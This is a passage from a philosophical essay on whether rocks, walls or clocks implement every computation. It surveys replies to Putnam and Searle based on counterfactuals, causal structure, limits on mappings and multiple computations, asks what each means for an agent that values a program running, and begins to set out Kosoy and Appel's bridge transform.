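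Tomasik also describes what giving the strange interpretations full weight would do to a decision. A person's uploaded mind runs on three computers, one in a blue room and two in red rooms, and has to bet on the colour of its room without seeing it. If it cares about the copies on the computers, it should bet on red, because two of the three will then win. If it is content to count copies in the walls, which win under some interpretation whatever happens, "it doesn't much matter what it chooses". Tomasik gives the wall copies extraordinarily low weight. A mapping that has fitted the wall's molecules so far does not predict where they will go next, so those copies almost never carry out what the mind decides.

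The roboticist Hans Moravec goes further than Tomasik. His *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) defends a kind of Platonism about minds. In the version Telepolis published, he holds that any mechanism, including the human brain, has some interpretations on which it is mindless and others on which it has a real mind. He thinks even random gibberish can be an image of a reality, though a less sharply focused one than a detailed simulation. In another essay, *Existence as Ascription*, he treats interpretation as the link between what happens in a machine and what a mind inside it experiences.

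Moravec can still choose between interpretations by using whichever is convenient. It usually helps to treat a robot as having a mind when we deal with it, and as a mechanism when we repair it. But convenience depends on having a purpose, such as getting on with the robot or repairing it, that doesn't depend on which interpretation we choose. An agent that wants only for H to run has no such purpose, so it can't use convenience to choose an interpretation.

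## The reply from counterfactuals and causes

Putnam's rock matches an automaton on one run lasting seven minutes. Most critics reply that implementing a computation takes more than matching it on a single run. A calculator adds because it would give the right answer to any sum someone might type, even if nobody ever types it.

In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang state this view, the counterfactual account, precisely. A system computes a function *f* if and only if there is a mapping *M* from its physical states to the inputs and outputs of *f* such that, for every input state *i* that something outside could put the system into, the system would reliably go from *i* into the physical state that *M* maps to *f*(*M*(*i*)). Nobody has to be able to supply the inputs. A laptop would still have the right dispositions on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants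 were ants too weak to press its keys.

The rock in the morning sun fails this test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a rock at temperature T may or may not go on to T+1, depending on whether it is morning or evening.

### Strong conditionals

Chalmers works out the same idea for automata. Putnam had to show that if the rock is in state *a*, it goes into state *b*. On the weakest reading, this is true if *b* followed *a* on every occasion during the seven minutes. Chalmers takes it to mean that the rock would go into *b* however it might have come to be in *a*, except perhaps in extraordinary surroundings. He calls this a strong conditional, and he thinks Putnam's rock fails to satisfy it in two ways.

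One problem is that the rock's actual transitions were unreliable. Putnam's proof requires the rock to be open to outside signals, so slightly different signals at 12:01 might have pushed it into a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam's omniscient being could predict the transition only because it knew what would reach the rock's boundary during the following minute. Chalmers objects that the being should not be allowed to use this information. He thinks using it to predict the next state is no more interesting than noting that if we fix the next state, the next state is fixed.

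The rock also lacks counterparts for states that the automaton never visits on this run. Suppose the table contains two more lines, in which C leads to D and D leads to A. An automaton that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's construction maps nothing to them. We could pick two conditions that the rock was never in and call them C and D, but we would have no reason to think that a rock in C would go into D. The rock reproduces only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it passes through on one run.

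Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition. A physical system implements an automaton without inputs, during a given period, if there is a mapping *f* from the system's states onto the automaton's states such that:

for every transition P → Q in the automaton's table, if the system is in a physical state *p* with *f*(*p*) = P, this causes it to go into a physical state *q* with *f*(*q*) = Q.

The word "onto" means that every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart, and the condition now covers every line of the table. The "if" has to be a strong conditional. Otherwise the lines for C and D would hold automatically, because the rock was never in either state.

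Searle's wall fails to implement WordStar for the same reason. Even if its molecules have matched the program so far, Chalmers thinks they almost certainly lack the causal organisation that the strong conditionals require.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) falls back on the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of any automaton running a given program on a given input. He argues that this is enough to show that no functional account can explain feelings. His conclusion follows only if, on a functional account, implementing the trace is enough for having a mind, and Chalmers denies that it is.

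### Whether these conditionals are too vague

Putnam had refused to explain causation by what would have happened otherwise, because he thought such claims rest on a vague similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that Putnam was discussing a different conditional, "if the rock had not been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*." To evaluate it, we have to decide which of the countless ways of not being in *a* is most like the actual world. A strong conditional needs no such comparison, because it covers all situations in which the system is in *a*, or perhaps most of them, however unlike the actual one they are. Chalmers compares it to the law of gravity, which holds whenever two bodies have the appropriate masses. A regularity that held only from 12:00 to 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, would not be a law.

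Chrisley adds that Putnam cannot reject possibilities just because they are not actual, since Putnam's own example of Smith, who twitches as he drops the stone, compares two possible histories. If physics is deterministic, those histories can differ only if their initial or boundary conditions differ.

The exception for extraordinary surroundings is still somewhat vague. Scheutz notes that a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field, so real machines also violate the conditionals in some surroundings. How much disturbance a computer must withstand is a question of degree, and we have to decide it. But this vagueness doesn't support the claim that a rock computes, since a slight change in the light could disrupt its sequence of states.

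### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then showed that a system needs only two very simple parts, a clock and a dial, to meet his own objections. A clock is a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever its surroundings. A dial is a part that has as many different states as we need and stays in whichever one it is in. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock. He claims that every physical system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

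Let [*i*, *j*] be the condition of the system when its clock is in state *i* and its dial is in state *j*. The clock moves on and the dial stays put, so the system goes reliably from [*i*, *j*] to [*i*+1, *j*]. We then build the mapping as follows:

1. Suppose the clock starts at 1 and the dial is in fact at 1. Map [1,1] to the automaton's starting state, [2,1] to the state that comes next in its table, [3,1] to the one after that, and so on.
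2. If some states of the automaton have not come up, choose one and map [1,2] to it. Map [2,2], [3,2] and so on to the states that follow it.
3. If any states are still left over, choose one and start again from [1,3]. Each new dial setting covers at least one more state and the automaton has finitely many, so the process ends.
4. For each state of the automaton, collect all the conditions that we have mapped to it. The system counts as being in that state whenever it is in any of those conditions.

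For the automaton in which A and B alternate, C leads to D and D leads to A, the mapping begins like this:

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | A |

The physical counterpart of A is therefore [1,1] or [3,1] or [5,1] or [3,2] or [5,2], and so on down both columns. However the system got into A, it is in one of these conditions, and when the clock advances by one, the next entry down the column is B. The same holds for the other three states. Someone may never turn the dial to 2, but if it had been at 2 when the clock was at 1, the system would have been in C and would have gone into D. So the clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial supplies counterparts for the states that never come up.

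The proof has a gap at the clock's last state, because no state follows it. Chalmers fills this gap by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, and he thinks most continuous systems probably contain one. Alternatively, we can drop the requirement that another state follow the last one, as we presumably would for a laptop that will one day break.

The result is hard to confine to a few odd objects. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, says that almost every physical system we are interested in already has a clock and a dial. If one doesn't, we can put a wristwatch inside it. Requiring parts that are reliable in absolutely all surroundings would rule out laptops as well as rocks.

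Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Their state-transition tables contain only unbranching sequences of states that end in loops, a structure that a wind-up toy also has. A person would have acted differently if the world had gone differently. Chalmers thinks that even the brain of someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed is sensitive to inputs, because stimulating the optic nerve or visual cortex would still change what happened next inside it.

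### Adding inputs and outputs

Each line in the table of an automaton with inputs and outputs gives a state and an input, followed by the next state and an output. The strengthened definition extends to these automata if the mapping also covers inputs and outputs and the conditional holds for every combination of state and input.

A clock and a dial are no longer enough. For example, an automaton might switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1 and stay put at every 0. If we map [1,1] to "even", then [2,1] has to be "odd" if a 1 arrives and "even" if a 0 arrives. The clock moves to [2,1] either way, and we can't give one condition both labels.

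Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing the clock with an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. One example is a device that makes a separate mark for each input, in order. We label each record with the state the automaton would be in after reading it. With the dial at 1, the empty record is "even", the record 1 is "odd", the record 10 is "odd" and the record 11 is "even". When another input arrives, the record grows by one mark, and the longer record already has the right label. Other dial settings cover any states that the automaton cannot reach from its starting state. So every system with an input memory, a dial and the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton.

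The condition about behaviour is a real restriction, because the system must be able to produce the right output whatever sequence of inputs it receives. But it doesn't have to arrive at the output the way the automaton does. Chalmers returns to the simple device that always prints 0 and the automaton that first tests the number for primality. Suppose we add a dial and an input memory to the simple device, and it receives the number 91 followed by five steps with no input. We map the device's record of this to the stage the primality tester would have reached five steps into testing 91. The device has only stored the number, yet it satisfies every strong conditional in the tester's table. Chalmers finds this quite counterintuitive, but he thinks we have to accept it for automata of this kind unless someone finds a further condition.

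One possible fix is to require that the internal states help produce the output, which the device's record doesn't do. But the primality tester's calculation doesn't affect its output either, because the tester always prints 0, so this condition might exclude a genuine tester. Chalmers leaves the idea open. He instead changes the kind of automaton, so that its state is a list of components that correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

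Without that change, most of Putnam's case against functionalism still holds. Two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. Chalmers also gives a shorter argument for the same result. By a standard theorem, any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. If the mental properties of two systems come from the simplest automaton sufficient for their behaviour, and the systems behave alike, then they have the same mental properties.

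These results assume that a system's inputs and outputs are the right sort of physical thing. Chrisley argues that we should decide in advance what counts as an output. If the output is a character on a video display, his office wall does not produce it, because changing the state of the wall makes no difference to the display. If we decide afterwards, we can't distinguish inputs from outputs, since both are just the state of the boundary.

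The following table shows which systems implement an automaton, with inputs and outputs of a fixed physical kind wherever the automaton has them.

| | If matching one run is enough | If strong conditionals must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton without inputs | Every system that never repeats a state | Every system with a clock and a dial |
| Automaton with inputs and outputs | Every system that gave the right outputs on that run | Every system with an input memory and a dial that would give the right outputs on any run |

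Strong conditionals therefore exclude systems that match an automaton by luck, but they do very little to ensure that anything inside the system is organised like the computation.

### Causes and dispositions

Chrisley's reply to Putnam relies on causation. Putnam treated Smith's twitch as connected to the breaking of the glass in the same way as the dropped stone, and Chrisley replies that a notion that can't distinguish the two isn't a notion of causation. At most, he says, Putnam has shown that computation is as widespread as causation. Chrisley wants a causal requirement because a computational description should let us predict what a system will do. Someone who knows which program a laptop is running can predict what it will do next, but someone using Putnam's mapping for the rock can extend it only after seeing what the rock does.

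Chrisley also rejects Putnam's premise that ordinary systems never repeat a state. A system might receive a stream of identical pulses and alternate between two states. Putnam could not map that system to an automaton with three states, because it has only two physical states.

These are good objections to Putnam's proof, but none of them rules out a watch with a dial. Each state of its mechanism causes the next, and we can work out the labels for tomorrow's states today. Chalmers proved his theorem for a definition that already contains the word "causes". To exclude the watch, Chrisley needs his other requirement, that a computation should have inputs and outputs of a kind fixed in advance.

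Klein (2008) proposed a dispositional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses alongside the causal and counterfactual ones. On this account, each transition must manifest a disposition of the system, as the breaking of a glass manifests its fragility. Suppose an oven heats a rock by one degree a minute, whatever the rock's temperature. A rock at temperature T would then reliably go to T+1, which satisfies the counterfactual account. But the rock has no disposition to warm itself, and its being at T doesn't cause it to reach T+1, so it isn't computing on the dispositional or causal accounts.

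The watch has the disposition by itself, while the rock has it only together with the oven. This difference matters if we want to know whether the rock has a mind. It matters much less to an agent whose loss depends on which computations the universe runs, since the rock and the oven are both in the universe.

### Honest models

Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, holds that to compute is to execute an algorithm. A computing system must therefore correspond to a specification of the algorithm and of an architecture that supports it, such as a set of registers and the operations that act on them. As Campbell and Yang report, he accepts only an "honest" correspondence, one whose labels support the appropriate counterfactuals and were not contrived after the event to give the right results.

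The wall that supposedly runs WordStar meets neither condition. Scheutz lists Copeland's objections. All the computing took place outside the wall, in the computer that supplied the labels. The labels apply only to the period of the recording, and they imply nothing about what the wall would have done otherwise.

Scheutz doubts that the two conditions are enough. He constructs labels under which any ordinary open system implements any finite-state automaton with inputs, by letting the *k*th input be whatever happens at the system's boundary during the *k*th interval. He argues that this rule isn't post hoc, because it is fixed in advance for all possible inputs. Because the labels apply only to one particular string of inputs, he concludes that they meet the counterfactual condition vacuously. This isn't very convincing against someone who specifies inputs physically, or who reads the conditionals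 as Chalmers does, since strong conditionals are meant to rule out vacuous success.

A watch with a dial is a more serious problem for Copeland's two conditions. Before anyone starts the watch, we can label every state it could be in, and those labels will support the counterfactuals. Copeland could still object that whoever wrote the labels did all the computing, but to make that objection a rule, he would need to limit how much of the computing can go into the mapping.

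He also requires an architecture. He denies that the solar system computes its own motion by an algorithm that shifts binary digits along a register, because the solar system contains no registers. Campbell and Yang argue that his account nevertheless implies that every deterministic system computes something. They readily accept this conclusion, and they think it follows more simply from the plain counterfactual account.

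### What the agent can choose between

Requiring strong conditionals helps an agent that wants program H to run somewhere less than one might hope. Rocks that match H by luck no longer count. But if H takes no inputs, a single clock with a dial is enough to run it, and the agent could hardly bring about a universe without one.

A simulated town that needs no input from outside is a program of this kind. At a billion steps a second, a year in the town takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, so the clock has to pass through that many distinct states. The clock can take longer than a year to do this, because a slower clock runs the town more slowly. So switching off the computer still makes no difference to the agent's loss.

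If the town exchanges letters with the outside world, and the loss specifies what physically counts as a letter, the agent has a reason to keep a suitable machine switched on. But it has no reason to prefer a machine that simulates the town over any other machine that has a dial, records what it receives, and would send the same replies.

Suppose the townspeople read all their letters but never answer them. Then a letter box with a dial on its side runs the town's computation if it records exactly when each letter arrives, for the same reason that the device printing zeros tests for primes. An agent that wanted the town for the sake of its inhabitants would have to be satisfied with the box.

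Specifying the letters physically also brings back the translation problem that values over computations were meant to avoid, because the agent must find paper or keystrokes again whenever its physics changes. The agent avoids that problem if the loss allows any physical state to count as a reply. But then even a town that answers every letter runs in the letter box, because we can label each record in the box with both the town's state and its reply.

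## The reply from limits on the mapping

A letter box with a dial can run a simulated town only because nothing limits how we label its records. We may count thousands of quite different records as one state of the town and work out the labels by simulating the town ourselves. Many philosophers therefore want to restrict the mapping as well as the conditionals it supports, but they disagree about which mappings to allow. A restriction chosen only because it excludes rocks would be little use to an agent that meets an unfamiliar machine, so each proposal needs another justification.

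### Parts in separate places

Chalmers traced the problem to automata whose states have no internal structure. A computer's memory has many cells and a brain has many neurons, and these parts affect one another. He therefore introduced the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of components [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ], each with a finite number of possible values, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Its rules determine each component's next value from the input and the present values of all the components.

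To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have an internal state that we can divide into [*s*¹, *s*², …, *s*ⁿ], with each *s* belonging to a different region of the system. We then map the values of each *s* to the values of the corresponding *S*. For every line of the automaton's table, if the system is in a condition that maps to the old state and receives the matching input, this must cause it to enter a condition that maps to the new state and to produce the matching output. As before, this must hold however the system came to be in the first condition.

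Consider an automaton that counts in binary, 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00, with one component for each digit. We might try to implement it with two clocks in different places, each of which steps through positions 1 to 4 and then starts again:

| Position | Digit shown by the first clock | Digit shown by the second clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

If both clocks start at position 1, they show the right sequence. But if the first clock is at position 1 and the second is at position 2, they show 01 and should show 10 next. Instead, the first moves to position 2 and the second to position 3, and they show 00. This happens because the clocks don't respond to each other, whereas in a real counter the first digit responds to the second.

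Putting an input memory in every component fails for the same reason. It works only if every component records the condition of all the components at every step. Chalmers calculated that a system with three components would triple in size at every step, because each record has to contain all three earlier records. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. An automaton with as many components as a brain would be larger than the universe before it had reproduced one second of the brain's activity.

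This restriction helps the agent a great deal. It applies even to automata without inputs, so a watch with a dial no longer counts as running a town that receives no letters. The letter box also no longer counts as running the town whose people never reply. But the restriction works only if the agent's loss describes the town as a list of components. If the loss describes the town only by a table of undivided states, the watch still counts as running it.

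Computers and brains work by the interaction of their parts, which is a reason to divide the state into parts that has nothing to do with rocks. The rule about separate regions is harder to defend. Chalmers stipulated it and noted that it seems to exclude some ordinary computers. A computer with virtual memory stores a piece of data wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to find it again, so the corresponding component has no region of its own.

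We can't just drop the rule, because if "the first digit is 1" could stand for any set of conditions of the whole system, a single clock with four positions would implement the binary counter. Chalmers suggested that a computer with virtual memory might directly implement a more complicated automaton that includes the pointers, and that this automaton might bear a suitable mathematical relation to the one we had in mind. The second step would then involve no physics, but someone would still have to say which relations are suitable.

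Shagrir describes a stranger case from Moore (1990). A single particle bouncing between flat and parabolic mirrors can embed a universal Turing machine, with the tape and the instructions encoded in the binary digits of the particle's position. The particle has no separate regions for the squares of the tape, so Chalmers's rule excludes it, though it is unclear whether that is correct.

Chalmers also thought his definition was too broad, because it counts the exploding system as an implementation. No such system could exist in practice, but he wanted to exclude it in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. He left the details for others to work out.

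Godfrey-Smith (2009) proposed that the microscopic states we group into one computational state must be physically similar. This rules out Putnam's sets, which combine unrelated conditions of the rock, but it raises the question of which similarities matter. In 1996 Chalmers had chosen not to object that Putnam's sets are unnatural, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support that objection. When critics later said that his own account needed limits on grouping, he tentatively suggested requiring natural types of state after all, as Shagrir (2022) reports in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He did not think it obvious how to state the requirement.

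Scheutz proposed letting a physical theory supply the groupings, as circuit theory already does for voltages. Shagrir replies that computer scientists can choose a theory to suit their purposes, but someone who wants to explain minds can't appeal to purposes without circularity. A rock might implement only simple automata under the groupings of everyday physics but a very complex one under those of quantum mechanics. An agent that adopted Scheutz's proposal would have to write a theory of physics into its loss, which brings back the translation problem.

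Even so, universal implementation does not follow from these unresolved problems. Shagrir thinks that Chalmers has gone a long way towards avoiding it. He says that anyone who still believes that rocks implement every computation needs a new proof, and he knows of none that satisfies the added constraints.

### Mappings that do the computing

Another approach ranks mappings by simplicity. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse 2019) treats an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions in the system, such as pressing a key. The interpretation must preserve counterfactuals, so that whatever would happen in the abstract machine has a counterpart that would happen in the physical system. The best of the rival interpretations is the one with the lowest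 Kolmogorov complexity, the program-length measure that Tomasik's weights also use.

Scientists prefer simple descriptions for reasons unrelated to the triviality arguments, so this criterion is not ad hoc. But it compares interpretations without limiting how complicated a mapping can be. It can favour arithmetic over word processing as an account of what a calculator does, but an agent that wants H to run must also know when a mapping is too complicated for H to count as running. The comparison also depends on how we write down the physical states.

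A related argument, close to Copeland's complaint about the wall, is that Putnam's mapping does all the computing. Suppose a mind goes from state 0110 to state 1011 while a pattern in blowing sand goes from 1100 to 1010. Comparing the two starting states digit by digit, and writing 1 where they differ, gives the key 1010. Doing the same for the final states gives 0001. Anyone with both keys can recover the mind's states from the sand. But nobody could have written the second key without already knowing that the mind would end in 1011. If we used the first key again, we would decode the sand's final state as 0000.

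David Manheim, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, describes a procedure of this kind and argues that the sand contributes nothing. The whole numbers would do just as well, because we could match each step of a program to its number. He compares this with reductions in complexity theory, where computer scientists translate one problem into another to show that the second is at least as hard. The translation has to be easy compared with the problem, because otherwise the translation itself could solve the problem. Putnam's mapping does not meet this requirement, because constructing it takes as much computation as running the program.

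The effort a mapping requires is different from its length. Short programs were a problem for Tomasik's weights because a short translator can compute H by itself. A limit on effort avoids this problem because such a translator has to carry out all of H's computation.

Several commenters on the essay objected that nobody needs to construct the mapping. Nobody has written down a mapping from a brain to its computational states either, and if brains compute, they do so without anyone writing one down. Manheim answered that the computing happens wherever someone ran the program to get the labels, even if that was long ago. His answer does not help if nobody ever ran the program and the labels exist only in the mathematical sense. A better answer is that the amount of work a mapping would require is a fact about the mapping, whether or not anyone does the work. Another commenter said that ruling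 out some interpretations still leaves open how to interpret the rest, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" might be too strong a word.

One can also require that the mapping be fixed before the program runs. To read a processor's memory, we measure the voltage at certain places on the chip and count anything above a threshold as 1. We use the same procedure for every program, and we can describe what the chip will look like when a program finishes without knowing what the program calculates. We can't say which condition of Putnam's rock means "finished" until we have worked out the whole run. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) similarly observes that people who build a machine choose its decoding map, so they know before it starts how its behaviour relates to the computation.

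Fixing the labels in advance is not enough, since we can do that for a watch too. A stricter version requires one mapping that works for every program, and the watch fails this because each new program needs new labels. But this version makes sense only for machines that can run many programs. A circuit built for one task may never run another, and nobody chose a decoding map for the brain. For these, the requirement can only mean that someone could state the mapping without doing the computation, which makes it a limit on effort again. Any such limit also has trouble with computers that work on encrypted data, because their states are extremely hard to read without the key.

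### Neither more nor less information

The robust mapping account limits what a physical state may reveal about the computation. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, present it as the main result of their 2024 book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a system implements a computation only if it meets three conditions:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map onto that value.
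2. If physical states *p*₁ and *p*₂ map onto computational states *s*₁ and *s*₂, then the transition from *p*₁ to *p*₂ maps onto the transition from *s*₁ to *s*₂.
3. Every physical state that maps onto a computational state *s* carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as *s* does.

The rock that warms in the morning sun violates the third condition. Its temperatures T and T+2 both map to 0, so someone who knows the temperature can tell the first 0 from the second, but someone who knows only the computational state can't. A watch with a dial fails in the same way when it supposedly alternates between A and B, because the dial's position shows how many steps have passed.

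We have good reason to accept this condition apart from its effect on rocks. Describing something as a computation leaves out most of its physical details, which should make no difference to the computation. If two voltages both count as 1, it shouldn't matter which of them a wire carries. Anderson and Piccinini base their conditions on physical information theory and argue that mappings which satisfy them also meet the earlier demands about causes, counterfactuals and similarity.

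Anderson and Piccinini conclude that their account rules out limited as well as unlimited pancomputationalism. The three conditions alone do not obviously rule out the limited version. Suppose an automaton goes once through four states, W, X, Y and Z, and we map each of the rock's four temperatures to a different one. No two temperatures share a label, so each temperature carries the same information as its state, and the rock seems to meet the conditions. Anderson and Piccinini also object to one of the main arguments for the limited thesis, that a thing's causal structure is itself a computation. They point out that even in a computer's circuits, we have to ignore much of the causal structure to find the computation.

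The account also needs a way to choose the physical states. The complete physical state of a laptop includes the charge in its battery, which may show how long a program has been running even when the program's state does not. The third condition would then exclude the laptop, unless we apply it only to certain parts, such as memory cells, and ignore small differences within them.

In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need a general line between legitimate and illegitimate mappings. He compares computing with counting. The same object may be one pack or 52 cards, and we only need to know which count suits our purpose. He would likewise choose among computational descriptions by how well they serve the aims of a science. This is reasonable advice for a scientist, but an agent whose only aim is for H to run can't use that aim to decide what counts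 as running H.

### Representations and functions

Some philosophers think that even a well-behaved mapping is not enough to make a system compute. Shagrir compares two systems with the same abstract causal structure. One is a neural network that works out how to place *n* queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The other is a spin glass, a magnetic material whose particles influence one another in the same pattern as the network's units. Physicists who applied equations developed for spin glasses to neural networks say that the networks compute, but they don't say this of spin glasses.

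Shagrir's explanation is that the network's states represent positions of queens, while the magnet's states represent nothing. This is a semantic account of computation, on which only representations can be computational states. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two difficulties. First, the mathematical theory of computation doesn't seem to mention representation. Second, if anything can represent anything under a free enough interpretation, then rocks still compute everything.

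On the mechanistic account, which Piccinini developed before the robust mapping account, a computing system is a mechanism with the function of computing. Its parts have functions, as an animal's organs do, and one function of the whole is to manipulate things such as strings of digits by a rule that depends on differences within them and not on what they are made of. Rocks have no functions, so they don't compute. The account also explains how a computer can make a mistake: if it breaks down while calculating *f*, it has failed to compute *f*, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed some other function.

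Both accounts are independently motivated, since they describe distinctions that scientists and engineers already make. They may still be the wrong restrictions for the agent. If functions come only from design or natural selection, an exact copy of a computer that formed by chance would not compute, even though the same processes occurred inside it. An agent that values a simulated town for the sake of its inhabitants might not care whether anyone built the machine to simulate it.

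### Two computations in one circuit

Most of these restrictions still allow a single machine to run several quite different computations. Shagrir's example is a gate with two inputs and three voltage levels: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). The gate produces a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
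|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If only high counts as 1, this is an AND gate, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. If medium also counts as 1, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

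Swapping the names 0 and 1 turns an AND gate into an OR gate, so this gate alone may not seem very worrying. But Shagrir combines it with a second gate, which is an XOR gate on the first reading (it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1) and an OR gate on the second. On the first reading, the two gates together add binary digits, so 1 and 1 produce 10, the binary numeral for two. On the second reading, both gates are OR gates, so 1 and 1 produce 11. No renaming of digits turns one of these computations into the other.

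Shagrir argues that we could use the same method to build a machine that runs an automaton with any number of gates together with a different automaton of the same size. He also describes a gate that is an AND gate on both readings but can be in a different state on each. A machine made of such gates could run two copies of one program at once, each in a different state. He doesn't claim that ordinary objects do this, and he allows that such machines might be inefficient and very costly.

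This is much weaker than Putnam's theorem but harder to avoid. The gates respond reliably to every input, and their components occupy separate regions. Each reading groups neighbouring voltages, needs only one threshold, and can be fixed before the machine starts. Connecting the output to something outside the circuit, such as a robot's arm, may not settle which reading is correct. Shagrir points out that the arm could also have three levels of movement, and we could then count slow movement either as moving or as staying still.

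Of the restrictions above, the robust mapping account gives the clearest reason to reject both readings. If only high counts as 1, the digit 0 means only that the inputs were not both 1, while a low output means that both were 0. The physical state therefore carries more information than the computational state. A high output means that both inputs were 1, so the second reading fails in a similar way and only the three-level computation remains.

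Choosing the three-level computation has a drawback. Shagrir considers a similar proposal, that a mind depends only on the automaton that captures a system's full causal structure, and calls it ad hoc. It would imply that a person loses her mind if some of her neurons turn out to have three stable states instead of two. If minds depended on robust mappings, she might also lose her mind in this case, even though her neurons still carried out every step of the two-level computation.

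*The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker 2022) gives the general result its name. The theorem is that some physical systems run more than one computation in a single physical process. Hemmo and Shenker regard this as uncontroversial and explain it by statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the exact state of a system to large-scale properties such as pressure. There are infinitely many ways to group exact states into larger classes. A system runs a computation when its motion takes it through the classes in the right order, and it may do this for several groupings at once, with nothing in its own physics to single out one of them.

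Hemmo and Shenker argue that a machine's surroundings cannot settle which computation it performs, because the surroundings are a physical system too. A laptop seems to be running a word processor because our eyes respond to the colours of its pixels and not to its other properties. But a measuring device might respond to one property of the laptop through electromagnetism and to another through gravity, and we would then have to say which of the device's own properties matters. Adding a second device to settle this raises the same question about that device.

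Hemmo and Shenker's own solution is that some physical properties of the brain are identical with mental states and determine which computation we perceive. This stops the regress, but it also means that minds are not computations. They also deny that the same kind of mental state can occur in different physical kinds. An agent that agreed with them would lose one of the main reasons for valuing computations.

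The agent with the simulated town has a less serious problem if its machine runs two computations at once than if it runs all of them. Suppose the machine is made of three-level gates and runs a thriving town on one reading and a ruined town on the other. If the agent's loss is 0 for a thriving town and 1 for a ruined one, the same physical event receives both scores. But the agent still has real choices, because switching the machine off stops both towns, and replacing its gates with ordinary two-level ones could keep the thriving town while removing the ruined one.

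The agent does have to decide how to combine the scores. It could add them, act on the worse one, or count only one of the readings. Chalmers was prepared to accept that one piece of matter could support two minds. In that case both towns would have inhabitants, which would be a reason to count both. An agent that counted only the thriving town would need a reason to ignore the inhabitants of the ruined one.

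## How the bridge transform decides which computations run

The replies based on counterfactuals, causes and limits on the mapping still match physical states to machine states, as the simple mapping account does, but they restrict which matchings count. The bridge transform doesn't need such a matching. Kosoy told Filan, as an informal version, that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

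Suppose a laptop computes a distant digit of π and shows it on its screen. The screen would show a 3 if the digit were a 3 and an 8 if it were an 8, while a rock in the yard would look the same either way. So the laptop, unlike the rock, gives us a reason to say that the universe runs this program.

Kosoy and Appel designed the rule for agents that have to work out their own place in the universe. Neither they nor Marcus Ogren, who wrote *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, seems to have answered Putnam or Searle by name. Using the rule as a reply to the triviality arguments therefore goes beyond what Kosoy and Appel have claimed.

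### Beliefs about programs and physics

The agent has beliefs about what programs output and about what the physical world is like, and these beliefs can depend on each other.

A computational universe *y* assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs can't tell which. Some programs never finish, so they have no output. Kosoy told Filan that a computational universe can give these programs an invented output, because no evidence could contradict it.

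A physical world *x* is a complete history of the universe, and Φ is the set of physical worlds that a hypothesis covers. One hypothesis may describe these worlds in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields, so Φ varies between hypotheses, while Γ stays the same. In the 2021 theory both sets are finite.

The agent expresses its beliefs as contributions. A contribution θ gives each possibility a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. If they add up to exactly 1, θ is an ordinary probability distribution. The definition of the bridge transform also requires contributions with a total below 1, because it deletes some possibilities without rescaling the rest.

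The agent's hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions over pairs (*y*, *x*), at least one of which is a full probability distribution. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning that it contains their limits. Lowering some of the weights in a member must also produce a member. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any member of the set gives it.

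The manifest facts α are the subset of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical world leaves open. With one program H that outputs 0 or 1, H is running if α is {0} or {1}, because the physical world then determines its output. If α is {0, 1}, the physical world leaves the output open, and H is not running.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example with one program H and a screen |
|---|---|---|
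| *y*, a member of Γ | An output for every program | H outputs 0 |
| *x*, a member of Φ | A possible physical world | The screen shows 0 |
| θ | Weights that add up to at most 1 | Weight 1 on "H outputs 0 and the screen shows 0" |
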